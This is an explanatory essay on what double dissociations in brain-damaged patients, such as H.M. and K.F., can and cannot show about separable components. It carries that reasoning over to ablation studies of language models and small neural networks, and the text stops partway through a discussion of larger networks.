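# What dissociation methods from neuropsychology can and cannot show about separable capabilities in AI models

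## Selective deficits in patients and in language models

In neuropsychology, a dissociation occurs when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. Neuropsychologists use dissociations to work out what parts the mind has, since two abilities that can be separated this way probably do not depend on exactly the same machinery. Researchers now reason similarly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They disable part of a model and see which test scores fall, or they take a problem the model gets wrong and pose it in another form. From the results they conclude that two of the model's abilities are separate, or that the model had an ability the first test did not bring out. Neuropsychologists developed this kind of argument, and found its weak points, by studying patients. Discussions of it usually begin with two people who had opposite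 memory losses.

### H.M. and K.F.

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from the brain of a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known in the literature as H.M. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that half an hour after lunch he could not name anything he had eaten, or remember having eaten. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, but he scored only 67 on a memory scale designed to give scores comparable to IQ.

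H.M. kept his short-term memory, the capacity to hold a small amount of material in mind for a short while. He could retain a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted him. Psychologists often measure this capacity by digit span, the longest list of digits that a person can repeat straight after hearing it. *Double Dissociation*, a study of the method by the philosopher Davies, reports that H.M.'s span was six digits forwards and five backwards.

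K.F. had the reverse problem. A motorcycle accident in his teens had damaged his left parietal lobe, towards the upper rear of the brain. Warrington and Shallice tested him when he was 28 and reported the results in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969). He could repeat a single spoken digit every time, but he got only 12 of 20 strings right with two digits and one of 20 with four. Yet he learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, where people without brain damage took nine on average, and he still recalled seven of the words two months later.

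Warrington and Shallice spent most of their paper testing whether something other than memory caused K.F.'s poor digit span. Mishearing was unlikely, because he made only two mistakes in 160 items when he just had to tap each time he heard a particular digit or letter. Trouble speaking was also unlikely, because he did no better when he pointed to digits on a card instead of saying them, and he got none of 20 three-digit strings right by pointing. But he did noticeably better when he saw the digits than when he heard them (19 two-digit strings out of 20, against 12). This narrowed the conclusion from a loss of short-term memory in general to a loss of short-term memory for spoken material.

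K.F.'s case mattered because it contradicted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which, as Davies explains, information reached long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. That theory could account for H.M., whose short-term memory worked while his long-term memory was impaired. But K.F.'s damaged short-term memory should have kept new information from reaching long-term memory. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". After K.F., the better explanation was that new material can enter long-term memory by some route that bypasses the short-term store for speech.

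### Dissociations, and why one deficit is weak evidence

A task is something an experimenter sets and scores, such as repeating digits. A capability is what a person or a model can do under suitable conditions. Digit span is a task, and short-term memory is the capability that psychologists take it to measure. A person can fail a task and still have the capability it is meant to measure. For example, a deaf person with normal short-term memory would score zero if the digits were spoken.

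In a single dissociation, damage or a change of condition lowers performance on one task and leaves performance on another largely intact. A double dissociation consists of two opposite single dissociations on the same two tasks. For example, the patient H.M. was impaired at learning new material but kept his digit span, while K.F. had an impaired digit span but could still learn new material.

People usually want to draw conclusions about components, which are parts of a system that contribute somewhat independently to what it does, like the amplifier and speakers in a stereo. A component need not have its own location. Bub and Masson (2000), in *Fundamentals of Cognitive Psychology*, point out that two memory systems might be in different regions of the brain, share a region but connect its cells differently, or even use the same cells under different biochemical conditions.

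A patient who has lost one ability and kept another may have damage to a single system that both abilities use, which is why researchers look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Someone with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, because running demands more of the same legs. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, make this point with people who are short of breath or stamina. They argue that a system working at half its capacity may be good enough for an easy task but too weak for a hard one, and add that presumably nobody can run without being able to walk. Running and throwing, however, can each be lost without the other, through a broken leg or a broken arm.

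H.M.'s case alone could be explained by a difference in difficulty. Perhaps forming a lasting memory is harder than holding six digits in mind, so any serious damage to a single memory system impairs lasting memory first. K.F.'s case makes that explanation very hard to maintain, because he formed lasting memories normally but failed to hold six digits in mind.

Davies traces this worry to the psychologist Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which predate both patients. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) found that rats lost a learned habit of telling bright from dim only after injury to one region, the visual cortex, whereas destroying any area of the same size abolished a maze-running habit. Damage to more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever it lay, seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while a simpler one survived the loss of as much as half. A rat missing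 a third of its cortex would therefore show a single dissociation between the two mazes, even though neither habit depends on its own region of the brain.

Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that if the same damage spares touch, this might show only that sight is the more vulnerable of the two. Better evidence would come from damage elsewhere that impairs touch and spares sight. He called the combined pattern double dissociation. His definition required the two injuries to be in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they wanted to identify the parts of the mind rather than locate them in the brain. Teuber also thought that a double dissociation was conclusive proof. Few would now agree, because the inference rests on assumptions about the mind and about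 what damage does to it.

A single dissociation can still be informative, depending on what the competing theories allow. Chater notes in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that one can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. K.F.'s case, for example, counted against the theory of the day even without H.M.'s, because that theory implied that no such patient could exist.

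The interpretation of a dissociation also depends on the tasks. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) compares H.M. with K.M., a man who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. In one task, the patients sorted cards by colour, shape or number and had to change their method when it stopped working. K.M. kept sorting by the old rule, which H.M. rarely did. In the other task, they looked at 12 photographs of faces and, after 90 seconds, tried to pick them out of a set of 25. K.M. made one mistake, while H.M. did badly, and no better than chance when another task filled the interval. This is a clean double dissociation, but Milner and colleagues suspected that amnesia had helped H.M. with the cards because he quickly forgot a rule that had stopped working. A good score therefore does not necessarily mean that the ability behind it is especially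 well preserved.

### What a language model consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. If the model writes out its working before it answers, that working becomes part of the input for the answer.

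The program's computations depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called next-token prediction, developers run the model on a huge amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Most developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks with rewards, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. The weights then stay fixed during ordinary use.

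Most current language models follow a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which contains two kinds of working part:

- Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head calculates how relevant each earlier token is, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. In "Mary put down the book because she", a head might bring information about "Mary" to the position of "she".
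- Neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the plainest version the function replaces any negative sum with zero. The resemblance to a brain cell is loose.

Heads and neurons add their results to the token's list of numbers rather than overwriting it. Later layers can therefore use the output of any earlier layer, and a model with one part missing may still have most of the information it needs. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

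A model's activations are the numbers that its heads, neurons and layers produce while it processes a particular text. They change with every text, while the weights stay the same. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons. In total it has 144 heads, 36,864 neurons and about 124 million weights. Today's leading models are much larger.

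Neuropsychologists study patients who already have injuries, whereas researchers studying a model have to cause the damage themselves. They usually do this by ablation, which means switching off or replacing the activity of chosen parts of the model to see what performance is lost.

### Scores and guessing

Researchers score a model by giving it a set of questions, comparing its answers with a key, and reporting accuracy, the share it got right. On a multiple-choice test, they may read the answer from the text the model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to the options.

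Raw accuracy can mislead when two tasks differ in how far guessing gets you. The chance-corrected score rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

In one of Warrington and Shallice's tests, K.F. heard pairs of four-letter strings and judged whether the two strings in each pair were the same or different. Half the pairs were the same, so guessing would give 10 right out of 20 on average. K.F. got 15 right, an accuracy of 0.75. Chance was 0.5, so his corrected score is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance is 0.25, the same accuracy would give a corrected score of about 0.67.

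Correcting for guessing matters when comparing two tasks. K.F. scored 75 per cent on recognising four-letter strings but could not repeat any of 20, a task where guessing is practically useless. The correction reduces the apparent dissociation between recognising a string and repeating it from 0.75 to 0.5. That gap is still large, but it rests on 20 trials, and someone guessing on the recognition task would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. The correction also does not make the tasks equally hard. When two strings differed, they differed by one letter, so a listener who retained only two of the four letters could still catch half of the changes. Warrington and Shallice warned against making much of the comparison.

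### Three questions to keep apart

Studies of selective deficits, in patients or in models, tend to conflate whether two capabilities are separate, whether a capability is absent, and whether it is present but not shown. These questions require different evidence.

To say that two capabilities are separate is to make a claim about how a system is organised, and testing it takes at least two tasks. To say that a capability is absent is to make a claim about only one capability, but the claim covers every suitable condition, including those that nobody has tried. H.M.'s capacity to learn a route was very weak but not absent, and it would have been easy to miss. He made no progress in 215 attempts at a maze with 28 choice points, which comparable people master in fewer than 25 attempts. Milner and colleagues then shortened the maze until the whole route fitted within his short-term memory. After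 155 attempts he ran it three times in a row without error, and he retained much of it six days later. The contrast between the two mazes does not make learning long routes and learning short routes separate capabilities, for the same reason that walking and running are not.

To establish that a capability is present but not shown, a researcher has to find a condition that brings it out and check that the condition does not supply the answer. H.M. once tried to identify objects from fragmentary drawings. An hour later he did not remember taking the test, but when he took it again he made 11 errors, down from 21. A tester who relied only on H.M.'s own report would have concluded that he had retained nothing.

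## The argument from double dissociation, premise by premise

The comparison between H.M. and K.F. supports a conclusion about memory only if certain assumptions about minds and brain damage are true. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The mind has components, and a task may depend on some of them and not on others.
2. Brain damage can remove or weaken components, but it adds no new ones (subtractivity).
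3. Before their injuries, the two patients had the same components, arranged in the same way (universality).
4. Components that escape the damage go on working as before (locality).
5. One patient fails task II and performs task I normally. Another fails task I and performs task II normally.
6. Therefore, each task depends on at least one component that the other does not need.

This conclusion is compatible with the two tasks sharing a great deal. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, gives the example of recognising faces and recognising objects. A patient can lose either ability and keep the other. This double dissociation suggests that each ability uses some part of the mind that the other does not. But it would be unreasonable to infer that they have nothing in common, because both evidently need the same early visual processing.

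### Does the mind have components?

Neuropsychologists usually assume that the mind has components, and some critics say they then present this assumption as a finding. The neuropsychologist Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, called the inference from strong dissociations circular. He noted that Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who popularised mental modules, had claimed that the brain must be modular to be knowable. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, criticised researchers who believe that patients' behaviour is enough to justify both the general assumption that the mind is modular and the particular modules they infer.

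K.F.'s case helped researchers choose between two arrangements of memory components, which suggests that the reasoning is not completely circular. Such cases are less useful for deciding whether the mind has components at all, because a researcher who finds no clean dissociation can always keep looking for one.

The argument also requires brain damage to be selective. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the usual assumption that damage can, at least occasionally, affect individual components and leave the rest of the system alone. Max Coltheart, a founder of cognitive neuropsychology, similarly wrote in *Disorders of Reading and Their Implications for Models of Normal Reading* that patients can test a theory of the components of reading if those components are separate in the brain as well as in their functions. If two components depended on exactly the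 same tissue, every injury might affect both, and no patient would reveal that there were two.

### Does damage only subtract?

Coltheart uses the term subtractivity for the assumption that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it" (quoted in Davies). Alfonso Caramazza, another theorist in the field, calls much the same assumption transparency. The argument needs it because researchers use damaged minds to learn about healthy ones. If K.F. had grown a new memory component after his accident, his good learning would be little evidence of how other people learn.

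Patients do find new ways of doing things, but Davies argues that this is compatible with subtractivity, since a workaround may only use existing components in a new way. Workarounds can still mislead, because they can produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same components. Chater imagines someone who stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After an injury to the right hand, the person can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left. After an injury to the legs, the person can no longer pick fruit but can write while sitting on a chair. Neither injury adds anything to the body, and the tasks differ only in which injury the person can work around.

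This risk grows with the time a patient has had to adapt. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, cites evidence that people can keep or recover a psychological function after a brain injury because brain networks reorganise and draw on new resources, without returning to their old arrangement. A defender of subtractivity can reply that the reorganised network still consists of old parts, but then it is hard to say what would count as a new part. K.F. had at least eight years to adapt between his accident and the tests that made him famous. Even if he learned words by a workaround, his results still contradict the theory, because the workaround got the words into long-term memory without a healthy short-term store, which the theory did not allow.

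### Does everyone start with the same architecture?

A double dissociation combines results from two people, so it is informative only if they had the same kind of mind before the damage. Otherwise, each might show how a different system breaks down. Davies explains that this assumption, called universality, is compatible with ordinary differences in how well a component works, but implies that a mind missing the component entirely is abnormal. H.M. fits the assumption slightly awkwardly, because his epilepsy may have made his brain unusual even before the operation.

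Universality applies only to people without brain damage. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have different injuries, and Caramazza argued that averaging their scores produces "meaningless entities" unless the damage is identical in every relevant way. Suppose one patient scores 90 on task I and 30 on task II, while another scores 30 and 90. Their average is 60 on both tasks, which doesn't show the double dissociation. This is why cognitive neuropsychologists often study one patient at a time.

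The assumption is harder to defend for developmental disorders such as Down syndrome, where there was never a typical adult mind to subtract from. The neuropsychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that these disorders provide no evidence about the components of a typical mind. The philosopher Machery, in *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that they do. When a reader suggested that the brain's ability to reorganise was a problem for his view, he replied that it seemed to support it. If a nearly normal mind can develop in an abnormal brain, then development must be fairly well protected against injury, and the resulting mind may still have the usual components. McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, are much more doubtful, because different developmental anomalies can produce contrasting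 deficits in a single system.

### Do the undamaged parts work as before?

The argument assumes that damage to one part of the brain leaves the other parts working as before. In 1994 the neuropsychologist Martha Farah criticised this assumption, which she called the locality assumption. She objected that the parts of the brain constantly influence one another, so an injury to one can change what the others do, even if the injury adds nothing new.

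Bergeron describes a computer model of reading in which one component recognises letters and another stores the spellings of known words. As letters begin to register, they activate words that contain them. Those words then send back signals that strengthen their own letters and suppress the rest, which explains why people recognise a letter more easily when it appears in a word. Damage to the store of words should therefore make letter recognition worse, even if the letter component is intact. Someone who saw only the test scores might conclude that the letter component was damaged.

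"Working as before" could describe the letter component's operations or its results. The component still performs the same operations on whatever reaches it, and it would produce its usual results if it got the missing feedback from somewhere else. Locality is plausible as a claim about operations but much less plausible as a claim about results. Davies commits himself only to the more cautious claim that undamaged components carry on as before as far as the damage elsewhere allows.

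That version limits what a researcher can learn from a failed task. The damage may be to a component that does the work the task is meant to measure, or to another component that supplies it with information. Either way, the task depends on the damaged part, but the researcher cannot tell from the failure what that part does.

### Classical, strong and trend dissociations

The argument above requires each patient to perform one task normally. Many patients with a selective deficit also have milder problems with other tasks, so Shallice distinguished three grades of dissociation in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988).

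To see the difference, suppose that healthy people average 50 points on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about 95 per cent of people usually fall within two standard deviations of the average. Suppose too that researchers count any score of 40 or more as normal. Three invented patients might then score as follows:

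| Grade | Task I | Task II | Why it belongs to this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 48 | 20 | Task I is normal and task II is far below normal |
| Strong | 36 | 12 | Both are below normal, but task I is very much better |
| Trend | 34 | 27 | Both are below normal, and task I is somewhat better |

Any of these can form half of a double dissociation. H.M. and K.F. together are an example of the classical kind.

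A cut-off between normal and impaired scores can turn a trivial difference into a dissociation. If scores below 40 count as impaired, a patient who scores 40 on one task and 39 on the other is normal on the first and impaired on the second. Davies therefore takes up a proposal by the psychologist John Crawford and colleagues to also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores.

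How surprising a difference is depends on how closely the two tasks go together in healthy people. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, examined how this correlation affects the probability of a double dissociation. The effect can be large. When two tasks have the same standard deviation, the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of its own:

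standard deviation of the gap = standard deviation of each task × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

The patient with the trend dissociation has a gap of seven points between the two tasks. How unusual that is depends on how strongly scores on the tasks correlate in healthy people. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the gap is about 7.1, and roughly a third of healthy people will have a gap of at least seven points in either direction. If the correlation is 0.9, so that people who do well on one task nearly always do well on the other, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2, and fewer than one healthy person in 500 will have a gap that large.

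A higher grade of dissociation does not guarantee a sounder inference. Davies notes that even a classical double dissociation can sometimes be a resource artefact, in which the two tasks use the same component but respond differently as it weakens.

### Why the argument is not a proof

The conclusion may be false even if the first five statements in the argument are all true. Chater's example of writing and fruit-picking is one such case. In another of his examples, one athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another gets them from putting the shot. Each can still manage the other's event because the two events press on different parts of the hand, though both use the whole hand. A part of the hand can be fit enough for one event and too sore for the other, so it does not follow that either event uses a part that the other does not use.

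If two tasks depended on different components, suitable damage would produce a double dissociation. But other arrangements could produce one too, so finding a double dissociation doesn't establish that the tasks depend on different components. Shallice gave an example with no relevant components. Two people have blind spots in different places, so that one sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. It would make little sense to conclude that the brain has one component for 9 degrees and another for 15.

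Chater also describes one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse pattern. He rightly says that people do not have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. But he accepts that there are presumably subtle chemical differences in how the body handles them, and the argument's conclusion requires only a small difference of that kind. The example is a good warning against reading too much into the conclusion. The blisters are a more serious problem, because even the modest conclusion is false in that case.

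The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that a double dissociation was logically insufficient for the inference. Two decades later he still defended the argument, saying "it is a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Davies's account of the alternatives helps explain this value. When a patient loses two abilities together, the abilities may depend on separate components that happen to lie close together in the brain. A single dissociation may reflect only a difference in difficulty. A double dissociation is hard to explain in either of these ways, so it leaves researchers with fewer rival explanations to consider.

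### How much is the evidence worth?

Davies doubts that cognitive neuropsychologists ever relied on a special rule of logic. He argues that theories in every science go beyond the evidence for them, yet nobody publishes papers claiming that reaction times mean little. On his view, neuropsychologists use inference to the best explanation. They compare theories by how probable each one is given all the evidence and by how well it explains that evidence, and a double dissociation can change how the theories compare.

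He illustrates this with G.R., a man who had trouble reading after a missile wound to the left side of his brain. The dominant theory at the time was that readers must turn print into sound before they can reach its meaning. G.R. read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". In the second case he got none of the sounds right but came close to the meaning. A theory with a direct route from print to meaning explained his mistakes much better than one without it, though the mistakes did not prove that such a route exists.

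In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher of science Clark Glymour asked a more demanding question about what researchers could reliably discover about the mind's architecture from patients. He concluded that this depends largely on what they are willing to assume beforehand. Davies accepts that data from patients may not be enough to identify the correct theory, but thinks it is enough if the data can favour one theory over another.

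Chater denies that double dissociation is a reliable general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind. In practice his position is fairly close to Davies's, because he too thinks that evidence from patients can constrain theories, as long as researchers judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. De Brigard (2019) examines the distinction between memory for facts and memory for skills in this way. Some philosophers had used that distinction to argue that knowing how to do something is fundamentally different from knowing that something is true. De Brigard argues that much of the evidence for the distinction, including the evidence from patients, is weaker than they supposed.

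The remaining disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose a double dissociation is three times as likely if two tasks use different components as if they use the same ones. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then favour different components by three to one. If shared components would produce the pattern almost as often, the double dissociation is very weak evidence for different components.

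The way researchers find their patients affects this calculation. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a general impairment that affects two tasks equally, and that their scores otherwise vary as in the example with a correlation of 0.9. By chance alone, about one patient will score at least seven points higher on task I than on task II, and about one will score at least seven points higher on task II than on task I. A researcher who reported only those two patients would appear to have found a double dissociation.

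Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone raise a deeper worry about selection in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), which Davies lists among the influential papers on the subject. They examined a standard double dissociation between two kinds of reading disorder and found that researchers had never settled on what counts as a pure case. Researchers with competing theories demand purer cases, so the list of reasons for excluding patients keeps growing. Newly discovered patients also keep prompting researchers to divide the mind into more modules. If this is right, finding more patients may not bring researchers closer to agreement.

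*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), a recent critique from within neuropsychology, takes up the same problem. It draws on Kurt Goldstein's observation in the early twentieth century that brain injuries usually affect more than one function and seldom abolish any function completely. Someone who believes in modules can say that a patient with a mixed deficit is not a pure enough case, and a critic can count the same patient as evidence against modules. A deficit can also depend on the situation. For example, a patient may be unable to produce a word when naming things but produce it when scolding someone.

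Ramminger and colleagues also object that double dissociations rely on injuries that no experimenter chose, which makes causes hard to establish. They would combine studies of patients with experiments that manipulate the brain and experiments that measure its responses. For example, researchers can briefly disturb a small area of the brain with magnetic pulses and see whether hand or arm movements suffer, or they can show someone a picture and record which parts of the brain respond. Because the disturbances are brief, researchers can also compare a person with the same person a few minutes earlier. That comparison depends much less on universality, and the brain has not had years to adapt.

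Recordings of brain activity are not an obvious replacement for patients, however. Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that the inferences neuroscientists draw from the brain about mental structure are less well supported than inferences from dissociations. Chater thinks that brain scans face many of the same objections as double dissociations, since two tasks can produce activity in different places even if they use all the same machinery and differ only in how heavily they use each part. One reason to side with Machery is that an injury can show that a person needs some part of the brain for a task. Activity alone can't show this, because a part can be active during a task that the person could do without it.

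Other critics think neuropsychologists have asked too narrow a question. Patterson and Plaut (2009), in *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain*, object to the field's reliance on single patients and dissociations. They think several decades of this research have catalogued fascinating deficits but explained relatively little about how the brain works. Coltheart replied that the complaint was misplaced because cognitive neuropsychology is about the mind, not the brain. But a list of components is incomplete even as an account of the mind. We learn something from H.M. and K.F. about the route into long-term memory, but not how a mind stores a memory.

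## What counts as a separate component

A double dissociation shows, at most, that each of two tasks depends on something the other does not need. Researchers often call that something a module or a separate system. These terms can mean at least five things, and a double dissociation is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

### Five meanings of "separable"

Jerry Fodor's sense of "module" is the most demanding. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, summarises Fodor's modules as hard-wired, innate and informationally encapsulated. An encapsulated module cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Davies adds that Fodor's properties form a cluster, so a component may have them to a greater or lesser degree.

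A double dissociation is poor evidence for a module of this kind. Some of the best-known examples involve reading, which was invented too recently to have innate components of its own. Double dissociations are also poor evidence of encapsulation. Martha Farah built models whose parts constantly influence one another, and *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) reports that damage to those models could still produce double dissociations. Coltheart's definition of a module requires none of the three properties.

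The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a less demanding test, in which two processes are separate if each can be changed without changing the other. Suppose people see a digit and say whether it was on a list they have memorised. If blurring the digit affects only the time they take to identify it, and lengthening the list affects only the time they take to search their memory, then identifying and searching are separately modifiable. A double dissociation supports this claim more directly than the other four, with two injuries in place of the blurring and the longer list. But Sternberg's claim is about processes, while a patient's score measures a whole task. For example, the athletes with blisters had separately modifiable scores, even though both their events used the whole hand.

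A third claim is that two abilities depend on different places in the brain. Davies finds two questions in Teuber's discussion of sight and the temporal lobes: whether telling things apart by sight depends on the temporal lobes alone, and whether the temporal lobes do anything else. A double dissociation helps answer these questions only if researchers know where the injuries are, and only for the tasks they tested. Teuber had evidence about sight and touch but none about recognising patterns by ear, so the temporal lobes might have served hearing as well.

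Components in different places can have the same function, as the two patients with blind spots illustrate, so a claim about distinct functions needs more evidence than separate locations. K.T., a patient with one kind of reading disorder, read every regular and invented word in a test but only 47 per cent of irregular words. W.B. read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that one component applies spelling rules while another stores whole words. Bullinaria points out that the same scores could come from components that work one after the other instead of side by side. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, add that a double dissociation does not show what the components specific to each task do.

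Finally, parts of a system may be specialised by degree, each doing more for some tasks than for others. Researchers have reported this for some units in large language models. In the brain, Plaut and Behrmann (2011) cite scans in which a region responds strongly to faces and more weakly to other objects. Damage there should impair face recognition more than object recognition, and damage elsewhere could do the reverse. We would therefore expect a double dissociation whether the parts were specialised by degree or strictly separate. The size of the smaller deficit is more informative, because if specialisation is a matter of degree, the better-preserved ability will usually suffer a little too.

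### Opposite deficits in a reading network

These inferences are hard to check in patients because nobody knows independently how the mind is organised. Researchers can check them in a simulated network because they know how they built it. The networks in this debate are related to language models but smaller. Their units resemble the neurons in a transformer, and each connection between units has a weight. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

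In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991), Plaut and Shallice tried to explain a reading disorder in which people can no longer sound words out and have to read them through their meanings. Nearly all such patients find concrete words easier than abstract ones. One of them, K.F., the man with the poor digit span, read 73 per cent of concrete words but only 14 per cent of abstract ones. The one known exception, C.A.V., read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. He could read "applause" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree".

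The network learned 40 words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact" that differ by one letter. Plaut and Shallice represented each meaning as a set of features drawn from a list of 98, such as whether the thing is living or has a duration. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7. The network worked in stages:

1. Units for the letters sent signals to ten hidden units, which activated a rough pattern of features.
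2. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the features and pulled the rough pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning.
3. Further units turned the meaning into a pronunciation.

Removing connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. McClelland and Lupyan explain that concrete words have more features, which the clean-up loop can use to compensate for a poor signal from the letters. Abstract words have fewer features, so they depend more on a good initial signal.

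David Plaut examined the damage more closely in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) recounts his finding that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. The average difference between the pathways reflects a real division of labour, although neither handles only one kind of word. Opposite deficits from damage to the same pathway don't reflect even that division, and a researcher who saw only two such cases might wrongly infer that one component handles abstract words and another handles concrete ones.

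Bullinaria thinks his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. Calling himself a cynic, he suggests that everyone might be less confused if they stopped using the word "module". He accepts that the two pathways are not modules in the conventional sense, but is not surprised that they contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This is a reasonable explanation of the average difference, but it does not explain how damage to one pathway can produce both deficits. The more relevant objection there is that a network with ten hidden units may depend heavily on each of them.

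### When one connection matters too much

Bullinaria and Chater had found this kind of dependence in networks with eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. Each network learned two tasks, a main rule and an exception. The main rule was to copy a string of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all the same, the network also had to flip each of the last three, so 11110010 became 11110101. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 followed the exception.

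They then damaged a trained network in several ways and counted the strings it got wrong:

| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled by the same factor | 0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50% | 25% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50% |
| Another connection removed | 41.5% | 0% |

The last two rows show a striking double dissociation, and each lesion removed only one connection. Bullinaria and Chater nevertheless doubted that it revealed two components. The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but a few units and connections still had a very large influence on the output. They argued that such a unit need not have any identifiable function, let alone the one the double dissociation seems to reveal.

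Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same problem, removed one hidden unit at a time, and found more order than this suggests. In the network they describe in detail, ten of the 16 hidden units each carried a single digit of the input, and removing one of these generally harmed performance on the main rule. Three others responded to the strings that called for the exception, and removing one of those harmed performance on the exception. The remaining three had no structure that Medler and colleagues could interpret, and removing one made little difference. The opposite deficits therefore reflected specialisation that the network had learned, but units that each carry one digit are not a component for the main rule in any ordinary sense.

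Medler and colleagues' second problem better illustrates how scores can mislead. A network classified logical arguments built on "if … then", "or" and "not both … and". When they removed one hidden unit, the network failed every "if … then" argument but made no mistakes on "not both … and". The unit's activity was tuned to both kinds of argument, although the errors alone would suggest that it handled only "if … then". Presumably other units could make up for its absence on "not both … and" arguments but not on "if … then" arguments.

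Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, used a much larger network and attributed double dissociations to chance. Their network had 200 hidden units and learned 3,226 English plurals and past tenses, such as "houses", "mice" and "went". They made 1,065 damaged copies of one trained network, each missing a different random 3 per cent of its connections. They expressed each copy's score on a given kind of word as a percentage of the undamaged network's score on that kind.

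Equally severe lesions had quite different effects. Scores on each kind of word formed a rough bell curve, and a few lesions improved performance. Some damaged copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argued that these cases came from the tails of the curves, and that patients whose cases are published may be unusual in the same way.

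The test probably exaggerated the spread. There were only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 right, so each noun lost lowered the score by five percentage points. The comparison between regular and irregular verbs, which had more words of both kinds, produced few cases in which the network did much better on irregular verbs. *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* (Plunkett and Bandelow, 2006), a later study of a similar network, concluded that double dissociations between regular and irregular forms should very rarely arise by chance, but that short tests make them much more likely. Chance is therefore a good explanation for a pair of patients who each took a 20-item test, but a poor one for patients with large differences on long tests.

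### Larger networks

Bullinaria and Chater's considered position was that double dissociations of this kind are artefacts of small networks. In Bullinaria's argument, a unit's answer depends on whether the total of the contributions it receives is above or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero and the total is 4, made up of 5 from one connection and −1 from all the others. Removing that one connection reverses the answer. If the same total came from 100 contributions of 0.04, removing any one of them would hardly matter. Bullinaria therefore compares the size of each contribution with the total:

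contribution ratio = one connection's contribution ÷ the sum of all contributions to that unit

He calls a network fully distributed when nearly all these ratios are well below one. In his simulations, a network with 30 hidden units had many contributions larger than the total, while a network with 100 had very few. He warns that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before the artefacts disappear.

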